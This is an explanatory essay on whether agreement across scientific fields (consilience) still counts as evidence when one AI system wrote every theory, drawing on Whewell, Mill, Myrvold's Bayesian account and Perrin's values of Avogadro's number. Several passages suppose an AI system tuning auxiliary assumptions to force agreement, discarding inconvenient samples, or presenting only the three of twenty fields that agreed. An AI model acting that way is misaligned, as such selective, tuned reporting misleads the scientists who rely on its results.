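# Whether agreement across scientific fields still counts as evidence when one AI system produced all the theories

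## What consilience is, and what has to be independent

Consilience is a kind of evidence for scientific theories. A theory has it when it was formed to explain one class of facts and also explains, without adjustment, a different class that played no part in forming it. A class of facts is a body of observations of one kind, usually the kind that a single field gathers with its own methods. The term comes from the Cambridge polymath William Whewell (1794–1866), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William Whewell*. Scientists have since used the idea more loosely, to mean that if several unrelated fields arrive at the same answer, the answer is probably right.

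The looser version assumes that different fields have different people working in them, which may no longer be true once an AI system can propose theories. Suppose researchers ask one system when the sea first cut a certain island in two. The system proposes a geological theory of how the land between the halves sank and how fast mud has settled there since, and the thickness of the mud gives a date of three million years ago. It also proposes a biological theory of how quickly DNA changes in a snail that lives on both shores, and the difference between the two populations gives the same date. Finally, it proposes a physical theory of how a volcanic mineral from the base of the mud holds on to the gas that its radioactive atoms produce, and the amount of gas gives that date too.

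If three groups that had never spoken to each other had got these results, most readers would consider the date nearly settled. But one AI system produced all three theories. This report uses the term "single-system case" for any case in which one AI system has produced the theories in every field whose agreement is offered as evidence.

The mud, the snails and the mineral are still three different things, and nothing the system wrote has altered them. But getting a date from any of them requires an auxiliary assumption, a further premise that gets from a theory to a prediction or from a reading to a measured value. Here the assumptions are how fast the mud settled, how often the snails' DNA mutates, and how much gas the mineral held at the start. If the system chose a mutation rate because it made the snails fit the geology, the biological date only repeats the geological one, and the reader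 has two results rather than the three there seemed to be.

### Whewell's tests

Whewell's account begins with how a theory is made. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (1847), he used the term "colligation of facts" for every case in which a mind finds an exact link between phenomena by bringing them under some conception. The standard example is Kepler, who saw that the positions of Mars recorded by Tycho Brahe lay on an ellipse. Kepler supplied the idea of an ellipse, which was not in Brahe's data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he could do so partly because he already had a very clear notion of what an ellipse is.

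If every theory contains something its maker supplied, two theories from the same maker may share some of that content before anyone tests them against the facts. Whewell had no particular reason to dwell on this consequence.

A theorist can easily supply the wrong conception, so a hypothesis has to pass tests. Whewell's *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858) lists them from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that the hypothesis fits the facts that prompted it. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, observes that this is already implicit in colligation, so it is hardly an additional test.

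Prediction is a stricter test, because the hypothesis must also get right facts of the same kind that nobody has yet observed. Whewell valued such successes highly and said that chance could not produce them. Yet his own examples include two theories he knew were false. Ancient astronomers, who had the planets moving on circles that themselves rode on circles (epicycles), predicted eclipses correctly. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning bodies, correctly predicted the results of many untried combinations. Whewell concluded only that a theory that predicts well must contain a good deal of truth.

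Whewell drops this caution when he turns to consilience. He wrote that no false supposition could be adjusted to fit one class of phenomena and then "exactly represent a different class, where the agreement was unforeseen and uncontemplated". Newton derived his theory of gravitation from the motions of the planets and the moon, and it also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Whewell found more cases in optics. The physicist Thomas Young calculated the length of a light wave from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result was very close to the earlier calculation from the colours of thin plates, such as the film of a soap bubble. This is the historical case most like the island, because two kinds of observation gave nearly the same value for one quantity.

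The remaining test is that a true theory gets simpler as it explains more kinds of facts. Whewell's comparison of two theories of light gives the clearest idea of what "without adjustment" means in practice. The rival to the wave theory held that light was a stream of particles, and it explained reflection and refraction well enough. To explain the colours of thin plates, its defenders gave the particles "fits" of easy reflection and easy transmission. Diffraction (the spreading of light past an edge) needed complicated laws of attraction, polarization needed particles with sides, and the splitting of light in crystals needed special forces coming out of the crystal's axes. Each class of facts needed a new assumption. Whewell compared such a theory to a machine whose parts "hold together only while he presses them", where "he" is the philosopher who built it. The wave theory also needed a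 new assumption for polarization, that the vibrations run crosswise to the ray, but that assumption then gave the law of double refraction in crystals without any further assumption.

Whewell regarded consilience and growing simplicity as almost the same thing. A theory that explains a new class of facts as it stands covers more without any additions. In the island case, a reader can count the rates and starting values the system had to choose afresh in moving from mud to snails to minerals, and ask how free it was in choosing them.

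### Mill's objection, and a later one

Whewell liked to compare the scientist to someone reading a cipher. Anyone can see the letters, but the reader has to supply the key. If his key makes sense of the visible part and also lets him correctly predict the text in a part that is still covered, he surely has the right one.

John Stuart Mill did not accept this, and he used the same comparison to object in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), in a passage that Coko quotes. Mill said that a wrong reading that fitted all the visible letters would naturally fit the few remaining ones too, for example if the inscription's composer had "designedly so contrived" it that it could bear a double sense. He also saw no special merit in consilience. He held that evidence weighs the same whether or not the theorist expected it, and that no amount of fit rules out another hypothesis that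 would fit just as well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as underdetermination, meaning that the data do not single out one hypothesis.

This objection succeeds against Whewell's claim of certainty, because a theory's fit with both classes of facts doesn't show that no false theory could fit them. It is a much weaker argument that the extra fit is worth next to nothing, because it relies on the covered part being a small remainder of the same text. A wrong reading of most of a page may well fit the last line too, but it is far less likely to fit a second page in another hand on another subject.

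Whewell's later comparison is closer to that situation. Writing against Mill in 1860, he asked his readers to imagine two people deciphering two cryptograms and arriving at the same key. In Coko's account, they do so independently. Whewell himself mentioned only that the decipherers were different people, but the comparison has little force unless they also worked apart. Mill's trick inscription is a weaker objection here, since somebody would have to contrive two texts that would both be misread with the same false key. However, the comparison also involves two theorists, while Whewell's definition required only one theory and two classes of facts.

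Whewell also argued from history. As far as he knew, no hypothesis supported by consilience had ever turned out to be false. Coko, following the historians of philosophy Laudan and Fisch, gives two reasons why this argument fails. First, a list of successes, however long, cannot establish that failure is impossible. Second, the two theories that supplied Whewell's best examples are not strictly true. Physicists now treat Newton's gravitation as a very good approximation to general relativity, and they have given up the ether, the medium whose vibrations were supposed to be light. Whewell treated the ether as part of the wave theory, listing its elasticity in crystals among the theory's hypotheses.

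Wavelengths are still real and measurable although there is no ether, and the pull of the sun and moon on the Earth's bulge still explains precession. So the agreement that impressed Whewell was good evidence for a quantity and for the form of a law, but rather poor evidence for the mechanism he imagined behind them. That is somewhat reassuring in a case like the island's, where the claim is only about a date. It would be less so if the system had offered the three dates as support for a sweeping new theory of how islands form. It also isn't clear that anyone can tell in advance which part of a theory an agreement supports. This looks easy in the case of the ether because we now know there isn't one.

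Both Coko and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy trace Whewell's confidence to his theology. He believed that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had planted the germs of those ideas in human minds. If so, scientists have a limited stock of conceptions to draw on, that stock suits the world they are describing, and it would be very strange for a wrong conception to fit two unrelated classes of facts. Coko argues that without the theology, Mill's problem returns.

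Whewell's theorists, like theories produced by a single AI system, had a common source for their ideas. Whewell counted this as a guarantee because he trusted the source. Few people would claim that an AI system's training data deserves the same trust, so in this case a common source should be treated, at least at first, as a reason for worry.

Consilience can still count as evidence, even though it isn't proof. A true or nearly true theory is more likely than a false one to fit a second class of facts, so learning that it fits should make us more confident in it. Mill's position requires much more doubt. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that he saw a real difficulty, but adds that he did not see how many of our beliefs we would have to give up if we applied his standard strictly. Most of our beliefs about atoms or the inside of the Earth rest on hypotheses that fit the facts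 but that nobody has checked by direct observation.

Agreement should raise the reader's confidence more when it would have been hard to get from false theories. False theories may agree very easily if the theorist is careless or a theory has many adjustable parameters. Independence matters because it affects how easily this can happen.

### Separate facts, separate theorists, separate checks

When people call lines of evidence independent, they can mean quite different things. Three of these meanings matter for consilience, and a body of evidence can fit one without fitting the others.

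Facts are separate when the observations in different fields come from different processes and instruments, so that one fault cannot corrupt them all. Whewell's definition requires this, or something close to it, since he insists on classes of facts "altogether different". Difference in subject is usually a good sign of separateness, but it is not enough. Suppose the island's mud and its volcanic mineral both came from one drill hole, and the crew stopped too early because they thought they had reached the bottom. The mud will look thinner than it is, and the mineral will come from a layer younger than the true base. The geological and physical dates will then both be too recent, and they may well agree because of that one mistake.

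The definition also requires that the new class of facts played no part in forming the theory. The facts may already have been known. Astronomers had known about precession for many centuries before Newton, but he did not build gravitation to suit it. For a human theorist, letters and notebooks can sometimes establish this. It is much harder to establish for an AI system trained on the publications of all three fields, because the system may never have had a theory of the mud before it read about the snails.

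Theorists in different fields, whether people or systems, are separate if they did not share assumptions or see one another's work. The two cryptographers add this condition, which Whewell's definition does not require. In his favourite example, the same man inferred gravitation from the planets and applied it to precession. In *Novum Organon Renovatum*, Whewell tried to name the discoverer of every step in his tables of the growth of astronomy and optics, but he did this to give credit. He nowhere treats a consilience as weaker because one person was responsible for both halves.

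The cipher example helps show whether he was wrong about that. If one person finds a key that works on the first text and then tries it on the second, it hardly matters that the same person does both when the second text is clean and complete, because he can't influence whether the key produces sense or gibberish. But it matters a great deal if the letters are worn and he must decide whether a scratch is an E or an F. Someone who already believes in the key will tend to see the letters it needs, even if he is entirely honest. A stranger who has never seen the first text would not have this bias.

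The value of separate theorists therefore depends on how much choice the theories leave. Where a theory fixes its answer exactly and its auxiliary assumptions are well measured, little is lost by relying on a single theorist. A snail's mutation rate leaves more choice, because a range of values might be defensible. An author who already knows the date from geology can pick a value that reproduces it without appearing to cheat. Strictly requiring agreement "without adjustment" would catch this in principle, but adjustments of this kind are hard to see from outside. Having separate theorists lets us be fairly sure that they did not happen.

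Keeping two theorists apart meets only half of the definition. Two people who have never met still fail it if they learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Two copies of one AI system running in separate sessions also fail it, because they may share nearly every assumption even though neither has access to the other's work.

Checks are separate when whoever judges that theory and facts fit did not produce the theory. Whewell says much less about this. He comes closest when he compares scientific verification to checking the accounts of a large trading house. Verification breaks up into small steps, just as the accounts break up into heads and articles, and "separate persons" can examine each article while other accountants add up the results. He wanted to show that one need not be a Newton to confirm what Newton found, because almost any single step is within the reach of ordinary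 ability. The comparison resembles a demand for outside checking, but he does not say that discoverers are bad judges of their own discoveries.

Whewell mostly leaves the judging to the discoverers themselves. He says the same mind must both form a new hypothesis and do the deductive work that justifies it, and that a supposed discoverer who cannot supply the justification has not made an induction. He relies on the discoverer's character to keep the judging honest. He admires how Newton tested his idea that gravity holds the moon in its orbit. The hypothesis required the moon to fall sixteen feet in a given time, and on Newton's first figures it fell only thirteen. A man too attached to his theory would have found some probable cause for the difference, but Newton took the result as a disproof and put the idea aside. Whewell concedes that people have often overlooked or distorted facts out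 of affection for their own hypotheses. That seems to me a strong reason to have someone else do the checking, though Whewell does not draw that conclusion.

When one AI system writes all the theories, there are by definition no separate theorists, however carefully it writes them. The checks can still be separate if geologists, biologists and physicists each test the theory in their own field against their own data. If the laboratory gives that job to the same system or another copy of it, the checks are no longer separate either. This loss may go unnoticed, because a review by a fresh copy can look like a second opinion.

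Separate facts are the most secure of the three. The mud settled and the snails bred long before anyone built the system, and different instruments measured them. The risk is in the steps between the instrument and the published number, where someone has to decide which samples to keep and how to correct the readings, and write the software that turns a raw signal into a value. Scientists in each field used to do this themselves. If the system does it for all of them, one fault can again affect every class of facts. For example, if it discards as contaminated the snails whose DNA points to two million years and keeps those that point to three, the biological date depends partly on the system's choice of snails.

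## How much agreement adds, and the limit a shared error sets

If the system kept only the snails that pointed to three million years, the biological date is weaker evidence than it seemed, though it may still count for something. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis, h, is that the sea cut the island in two about three million years ago, and a field agrees with h when its theory and its facts give a date close to that. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the field would agree if h is true, divided by the probability that it would agree if h is false. If the mud would give a date near three million years nine times in ten when h is true, and one time in ten when h is false, the ratio is 9.

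The ratio multiplies the odds. A sceptical reader who gives h one chance in a hundred starts at odds of 1 to 99. The mud has a ratio of 9, so it raises her odds to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. A ratio of 1 would not change her odds, even if h had predicted the evidence perfectly, because the evidence would have been just as probable without h.

Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians often take the logarithm of the ratio and call it the weight of evidence. In base 2, the unit is the bit. Each bit doubles the odds, so a ratio of 9 is about 3.2 bits. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, gives an example in which witnesses who may be lying report on which of several boxes is in play. Two reports favour one box, with a weight of 0.58 each (in base 10), and a third counts against it, with a weight of −0.67. The sum is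 0.49, which gives that box a probability of about 76 per cent. The weights can be added because, once we know which box is in play, one witness's report has no bearing on another's. The same may not be true of theories by a single author.

### Myrvold's sum

When the facts do bear on one another, the sum needs a correction. Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, gives the correction and notes that the economist John Maynard Keynes had published essentially the same equation in 1921. For a set of facts e:

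weight of all the facts together = sum of their separate weights + I(e|h) − I(e|not-h)

Here I is the mutual information of the facts, which measures how much they inform us about one another on a given assumption x. For two facts it is

I(e₁, e₂|x) = log₂ [ P(e₁ and e₂|x) / ( P(e₁|x) × P(e₂|x) ) ]

With more facts, the numerator is the probability of all of them together, and the denominator is the product of their separate probabilities. The value of I is zero if learning e₁ leaves the probability of e₂ unchanged, positive if it raises that probability, and negative if it lowers it.

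The equation follows from ordinary probability and doesn't depend on any particular view of science. By the definition of I, the joint probability of the facts is the product of their separate probabilities, multiplied by 2 to the power I. The sum comes from writing this out once for h and once for not-h, dividing, and taking logarithms.

Myrvold's illustration uses two reports of ten coin flips, both of which read HHHTTHTHHT. On one hypothesis, both reports describe the same ten flips of a single fair coin. On the other, each report describes a different fair coin. Neither report favours either hypothesis on its own, because a fair coin produces any particular sequence of ten with probability 1/1,024, so their separate weights are zero. But if there was one coin, the first report determines the second, whereas if there were two, the first gives no information about the second and they match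 with probability only 1/1,024. The matching pair is therefore 1,024 times more probable on the one-coin hypothesis. All of this evidence comes from the mutual information between the reports, which is 10 bits if there was one coin and zero if there were two.

The matching reports are evidence of a common source, and so are the matching dates from mud, snails and minerals. The source of the dates could be the arrival of the sea three million years ago, which would have left traces in all three. It could also be the AI system that wrote the three theories.

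In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, Myrvold applied the same idea to Newton. Suppose that the sun pulls on every planet with a single force, which varies as some power of the distance. The planets' periods lengthen with distance from the sun in a way that requires this power to be −2. Each orbit also gives a value by itself, because its long axis stays almost still and would rotate noticeably if the power differed even slightly from −2. On Newton's hypothesis, an astronomer who knew only that the axes stay almost still could have worked out how the periods vary with distance. Without the hypothesis, there was no reason to expect the two facts to be connected, so their agreement is evidence beyond what either contributes alone.

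The island is a simpler case because h already specifies the date. If the sea did arrive three million years ago, each field has its own chance of finding that date, and getting it right from the mud doesn't change the chance of getting it right from the snails. I(e|h) is then zero, so the correction reduces to −I(e|not-h), which depends on how much we can learn about one field's result from another's if the date is wrong.

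This last term depends on who produced the theories. If h is false and three strangers did the work, a geological date of three million years is a fluke and gives us no reason to expect the same wrong date from the snails. But if one system did all the work, the geological date does give us a reason, because whatever misled the system about the mud may also have misled it about the snails.

### Does a common explanation count for more?

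Myrvold also considers the hypothesis that there were two fair coins and their sequences just happened to match. This coincidence hypothesis makes each report a perfect guide to the other, exactly as the one-coin hypothesis does, so it gets the same 1,024-fold boost over the plain two-coin hypothesis. Myrvold argues that the boost only cancels a lower starting credence, because the coincidence hypothesis adds a very unlikely condition and should have started with 1/1,024 of the credence we gave to the plain two-coin hypothesis.

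The philosopher Marc Lange objected to an earlier version of Myrvold's account with an example from Einstein, who proposed in 1905 that light comes in quanta. The rival hypothesis is that light does not come in quanta but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. Both hypotheses connect the phenomena equally well, but Lange holds that Einstein took the phenomena to support the quantum hypothesis more strongly, because only that hypothesis explains them by a common origin. Myrvold replies that probability theory does not allow for this extra support. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence raises their probabilities by the same factor, and the coincidence hypothesis remains much less probable because it already was before the evidence was considered.

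Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, argues that common explanations can have an advantage in those starting probabilities. He borrows from Lange the example of a patient with pleuritis (an inflammation around the lungs) and a facial rash. Lupus would explain both symptoms, but so would flu together with an unrelated condition called Bloom's syndrome. Suppose that the symptoms are equally probable either way and that each of the three illnesses affects one patient in a thousand. Lupus then starts at one in a thousand, while flu and Bloom's syndrome together start at one in a million, because the probabilities of independent illnesses multiply. The common explanation is therefore a thousand times more probable before the doctor considers the symptoms.

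Still, Blanchard rejects Lange's stronger claim. A hypothesis that traces two facts to one brute coincidence is, by his measure, as coherent as one that traces them to a real cause. We usually prefer the real cause because the coincidence was so improbable to start with. Myrvold adds that even the advantage of lupus depends on how common the illnesses are. If the combination of the other two illnesses were more common than lupus, the doctor should favour the combination. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue in *Unification and Surprise* that finding a unified theory can add support of its own if nobody expected one to exist.

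I think Myrvold and Blanchard have a stronger argument than Lange, and the island example shows why the disagreement matters. The sea's arrival three million years ago would explain why the three fields agree, but so would a single mistake that the system carried into all three. Both are common explanations, and the second is no less unified than the first, so a general preference for common explanations can't decide between them. We have to ask how probable such a mistake was in the first place.

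Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, use "co-explanation" to mean how well an explanation predicts the pattern of the facts, beyond predicting each fact separately. They suggest that conspiracy theorists may overrate co-explanation relative to simplicity. The believer is impressed that one story connects everything and pays too little attention to the elaborate hidden arrangements the story requires. Readers could easily make the same mistake with an AI system that can write a connecting theory for almost any set of fields.

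### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that each field agrees with probability 0.9 if h is true and 0.1 if h is false, and that the fields are independent in both cases. Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real system. Each field that agrees then multiplies the odds of h by 9, so the combined likelihood ratio is 9 for one field, 81 for two, 729 for three and 59,049 for five.

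Now allow for a shared error, one mistake that would make theories in several fields agree although h is false. Perhaps the system absorbed a wrong date of three million years from an old textbook and leans towards it whenever it has to choose an auxiliary assumption. Let c be the probability of such an error given that h is false, and set it at 0.05. When the error is present, each field agrees at the 0.9 rate, just as it would if h were true. The probability that all n fields agree although h is false is then

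c × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.1ⁿ

If h is true, the probability that they all agree is still 0.9ⁿ. Dividing this by the expression above gives

likelihood ratio = 1 / ( c + (1 − c)/9ⁿ )

With c at 0.05, the ratio is about 6.4 for one field, 16.2 for two, 19.5 for three and 20.0 for five. As the number of fields grows, (1 − c)/9ⁿ approaches zero, so the ratio approaches its upper limit of 1/c, which is 20 here. The table gives the same calculation for other values of c.

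| Probability of a shared error, c | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 5 fields | Ceiling, 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 81 | 729 | 59,049 | none |
| 0.001 | 8.9 | 75 | 422 | 983 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The limit does not depend on the choice of 0.9 and 0.1. It requires only that a shared error would make the whole body of agreement as probable as the truth would. The agreement then has a probability of at least c × P(e|h) when h is false, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/c. Neither better instruments in each field nor a hundred more fields would raise this limit.

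Myrvold's sum separates the support each field gives on its own from the support lost because their errors are correlated. Take two fields, with c at 0.05. If h is false, a single field agrees with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. Its ratio is therefore 0.9/0.14, or about 6.4, which gives a weight of about 2.68 bits. Two such weights add up to 5.37 bits. If h is false, both fields agree with probability 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.05, whereas independent fields with the same individual rates would both agree with probability 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196. So I(e|not-h) is log₂(0.05/0.0196), about 1.35 bits. Since I(e|h) is zero, the mutual-information term is about −1.35 bits. The total is 4.02 bits, which corresponds to the ratio of 16.2 in the table.

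Without any shared error, agreement between two fields would have supplied 6.34 bits of evidence, so the error removes 2.32 bits. A little under one bit is lost because each field is less reliable by itself, and the rest is lost because the fields now tend to fail together. With more fields, the second cause accounts for a growing share of the loss. Once three fields agree, a fourth and a fifth together add less than 0.04 of a bit.

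Agreement among five independent fields would raise the sceptical reader's probability from 1 per cent to 99.8 per cent. If the five fields have a 5 per cent chance of a shared error, their agreement should raise it only to about 17 per cent, and it should stay near there however many more fields the system adds.

How small c must be before it can be ignored depends on how many fields agree. A shared error cuts the ratio roughly in half when c is 1/9ⁿ, which is about one in eighty for two fields and one in 59,000 for five. Anyone who quotes odds of 59,049 to 1 for five fields is in effect claiming that the chance of a shared error is far below one in 59,000. It is hard to see how anyone could know that about five groups of human scientists, who have read some of the same textbooks, and harder still to see how anyone could know it about one AI system.

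### When a failure agrees better than the truth does

In the worked example, a shared error produces agreement exactly as often as the truth does. If it produces agreement more often, further agreement can weaken the case. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this in *Too good to be true* with an imaginary Roman pot, found in Britain, that came from either a British or an Italian workshop. British clay contains a trace element, and a test for it is right 70 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added large amounts of the element during production. Half of these makers were British and half Italian, and their pots test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made.

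If the odds start even, the first few positive results make a British origin more probable. Confidence peaks after five positives in a row and then falls back towards 50 per cent. An ordinary British pot would test negative now and then, so a long unbroken run suggests that the pot is one of the treated ones, for which the test is worthless.

Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. In earlier experiments, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimate that they pick out an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They suppose that 1 per cent of line-ups are so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand has this bias, ten unanimous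 witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

In these cases the failure can occur whether or not h is true, whereas c is the probability of a shared error given that h is false. This makes no difference to the worked example, because the fields would still agree at the 0.9 rate if the system also leaned towards three million years when that was the right date. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the system makes every field agree whatever the true date. As fields are added, the ratio then rises to about 14.6 at three fields, before falling to 7.6 at ten and 3.3 at twenty. Sound methods sometimes miss the right date, so perfect agreement across twenty fields should make a reader suspect the system.

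The ratio can rise past 1/c if a shared error is less likely to produce agreement. If that probability were 0.6 in each field instead of 0.9, five fields would give a ratio of about 150, and each further field would multiply it by roughly one and a half. Gunn and colleagues describe something similar for a pot on which the spoiled test still works a little, where confidence falls at first but eventually climbs again as results accumulate. So 1/c is a strict limit only for errors that produce agreement about as often as the truth would. A bias towards one particular date would probably do this, because it pulls every field to the same number, whereas general carelessness with data would scatter the dates.

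### Does it matter who wrote the theories?

There is a respectable argument that the author should make no difference here, because the probability of the facts given a theory depends only on the theory and the facts. If gravitation implies that the equinoxes precess, it does so whether or not Newton proposed it. If three human groups had written the same island theories word for word, the findings about the mud, the snails and the mineral would be just as probable given those theories.

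Mill and Keynes both argued in this spirit, though their subject was whether successful predictions deserve extra credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* quotes Keynes's view that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes a disagreement in which one side thinks that support depends only on the logical relation between evidence and theory, and the other thinks that it also depends on how the theory was developed and tested. The second side includes Leibniz, Peirce, Popper and Kuhn, whom Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists among those who thought that a theory gains less support from facts already known when its author proposed it.

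Keynes's side is right about the island if outsiders can redo the work themselves. Suppose geologists measure how fast mud settles there, biologists establish the snails' mutation rate from their own samples, and physicists analyse fresh pieces of the mineral. Each group then works through the derivation and gets three million years. The system has now only told them where to look, so its mistakes can no longer affect the result, and c is just the chance that the three groups share a mistake of their own.

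Outsiders can correct for tuning without knowing who did it if they can see how much freedom the theory had. Suppose biologists consider ten mutation rates equally defensible, and only one makes the snails' date match the mud's. A hypothesis that combines the date with that rate fits the snail data very well, but it should start with a tenth of the credence given to the date alone. As with the coincidence hypothesis about the coins, the lower starting credence roughly cancels the better fit. When the fit is averaged over all ten rates, the snail data may hardly favour three million years over any other date.

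The argument fails when outsiders have only the system's own report that the fields agree, because they must then infer the agreement from the report. The probability of that report if h is false depends on whether the system repeats its mistakes from one field to the next, whether it adjusts one field to suit another, and whether it would have reported a failure. These are facts about the system, and reading the theories more carefully will not settle them. *A defense of Columbo* describes a similar case, in which witnesses who agree are each more believable than they were alone, but some doubt remains about whether any of them told the truth.

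The ordinary theory of evidence can handle this if we are careful about what the evidence is. The calculation should include the author whenever the evidence includes something the author did. Castellani and colleagues take similar care, for a different purpose, in defining the hypothesis. They define it as the theory that particular scientists developed at a particular time, rather than by its content. That lets them treat the fact that the theory turned out to be unifying as a discovery, and so as possible evidence.

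Outsiders may also check everything they receive, find nothing wrong, and still need to know about the author. Suppose a system tries twenty fields, finds three that agree with h, and presents only those three. Specialists repeat the work in all three and confirm it. Using the rates from the worked example and assuming no shared error, they calculate a ratio of 729. But if h is false, the chance that at least three of the twenty fields agree by luck is about 32 per cent, and if h is true, it is practically certain that at least three will agree. The correct ratio is therefore about 3. The three theories may be flawless, but the specialists' ratio is too high because it leaves out the other seventeen fields.

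The seventeen failures are evidence too, as a defender of Keynes could reply, and a reader who had all the evidence would not have to ask where the theories came from. But readers rarely have all of it. A human scientist who wanted to try twenty fields would need years and probably nineteen collaborators, some of whom would tell others about the failures. If an AI system can do the same work alone and with little effort, readers could be missing much more of the evidence than they are used to.

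Most real cases will lie somewhere between a full repetition and a bare report. Outsiders might, for example, rework the derivations but accept the data as the system cleaned them. This would remove shared errors that come from the derivations but leave those that come from the cleaning. If their checks caught nine out of ten shared errors and let everything else through, the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 20 to 200, and three agreeing fields would give a ratio of about 159 instead of 19.5. That would be a large improvement, but still well short of the 729 that three independent fields would give.

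## Separate routes to one quantity: the case for atoms

Three agreeing fields are few compared with the thirteen phenomena that the French physicist Jean Perrin (1870–1942) brought together as evidence for atoms. These phenomena range from the friction of a gas to the decay of radium, and each gives a value for the same quantity, Avogadro's number, or N. This is the number of molecules in a gramme molecule of a substance. A gramme molecule of oxygen is 32 grams, and one of hydrogen is 2 grams. Scientists had argued for most of a century about whether atoms and molecules existed, and historians widely credit Perrin with ending the argument.

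Perrin (1916) listed the thirteen values at the end of *Atoms*. They appear below with a note on what turns each reading into a number. The modern value, in the same units, is 60.2.

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²²) | What turns the reading into N |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | Collisions between spherical molecules |
| Suspended grains: distribution by height | 68.3 | Gas laws extended to visible grains |
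| Suspended grains: displacements | 68.8 | Einstein's theory of Brownian movement |
| Suspended grains: rotations | 65 | The same |
| Suspended grains: diffusion | 69 | The same |
| Clouding of a fluid near its critical point | 75 | Random fluctuations in density |
| Blue of the sky | 60 (Perrin adds a question mark) | The same |
| Spectrum of a hot furnace (black body) | 64 | Planck's law of radiation |
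| Charged droplets in a gas | 68 | Charge of one ion, compared with electrolysis |
| Radioactivity: charge carried | 62.5 | Count of particles, and the charge on each |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | Count of particles, and the volume of gas |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | Count of particles, and the rate of decay |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 | Count of particles, their speeds and the heat |

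Perrin thought this agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". Myrvold compares the case to his coin example. If atoms exist, the thirteen phenomena are all ways to measure one number, so the results should agree. If matter is infinitely divisible, there is no such number, and a sceptic has to attribute the agreement to coincidence.

### From the reading to the number

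The oldest route starts with the friction inside a gas. A spinning disc slowly drags round a second disc hung above it, and the strength of the drag gives the gas's viscosity. James Clerk Maxwell calculated that the viscosity should be about a third of the product of the gas's density, the average speed of its molecules and their mean free path, which is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. The density and speed were known, so the viscosity gave the mean free path. Rudolf Clausius had a way to calculate from this path the total surface of all the molecules in a gramme molecule, provided they are spheres. Johannes van der Waals got their total volume from the way a compressed gas departs from the ordinary gas law. The surface and the volume together determine how large each molecule is and how many there are.

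Clausius mistakenly took the free path to be the same whether or not the other molecules were moving, and Maxwell supplied the missing factor of √2. Because N depends on the cube of the surface, the error would have given about 175 for argon instead of 62.

Even after that correction, Perrin put the probable error at 30 per cent. The answer also depended on the gas: oxygen gave 40, nitrogen 45, carbon monoxide 50 and argon 62. The table includes only argon's value, which Perrin had good reason to prefer because argon molecules are single atoms and so more nearly spherical, but it was still a choice. He admitted that the kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules, relied on too many hypotheses to be fully convincing by itself, so he wanted "entirely independent routes" to the same values.

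Perrin's own experiments used Brownian movement, the endless irregular motion of microscopic grains in a liquid. Air gets thinner with height, and by Laplace's law each equal climb reduces the pressure by the same ratio. In pure oxygen at 0°C, the pressure halves every five kilometres, and in a gas of heavier molecules it would halve over a shorter distance. Perrin supposed that grains in a liquid would settle into the same pattern over a tiny height.

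Suppose that at the same temperature the number of grains halves every 0.005 millimetres, a billionth of the distance for oxygen. Each grain must then weigh a billion times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for buoyancy. If the grain weighs 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams in the liquid, the molecule weighs 5 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain 64 × 10²² molecules.

Perrin had to count grains at different levels and find their size and density. He also had to assume that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a gas molecule. Jacobus van 't Hoff had already extended the gas laws to dissolved molecules, and Perrin extended them again to particles he could see. Van Fraassen (2008) calls Perrin's extension a "blithe addition" to the theory in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, though he notes that Perrin argued for it and presented it as a hypothesis.

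The number of grains fell off as Laplace's law requires. In 1908 Perrin compared the pressure the grains exerted with the pressure that kinetic theory, using a value of N from gas viscosity, predicted for molecules, and found the two nearly equal. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, regards the two determinations as theoretically independent because they rest on different phenomena and auxiliary assumptions.

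Einstein's theory gave a second way to use the grains. An observer records how far a grain has wandered along one direction after a time t, and repeats this many times. The average of the squared distances should be

RTt / (3πηaN)

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid and a the radius of the grain. Everything except N can be measured. The Einstein Papers record that Victor Henri's earlier measurements had disagreed with the theory, and attribute Perrin's success partly to his methods for preparing grains of controlled size. This formula relies on Stokes' law for the friction on a small sphere. It also relies on the assumption Perrin had made about height, that a grain has the average energy of a molecule.

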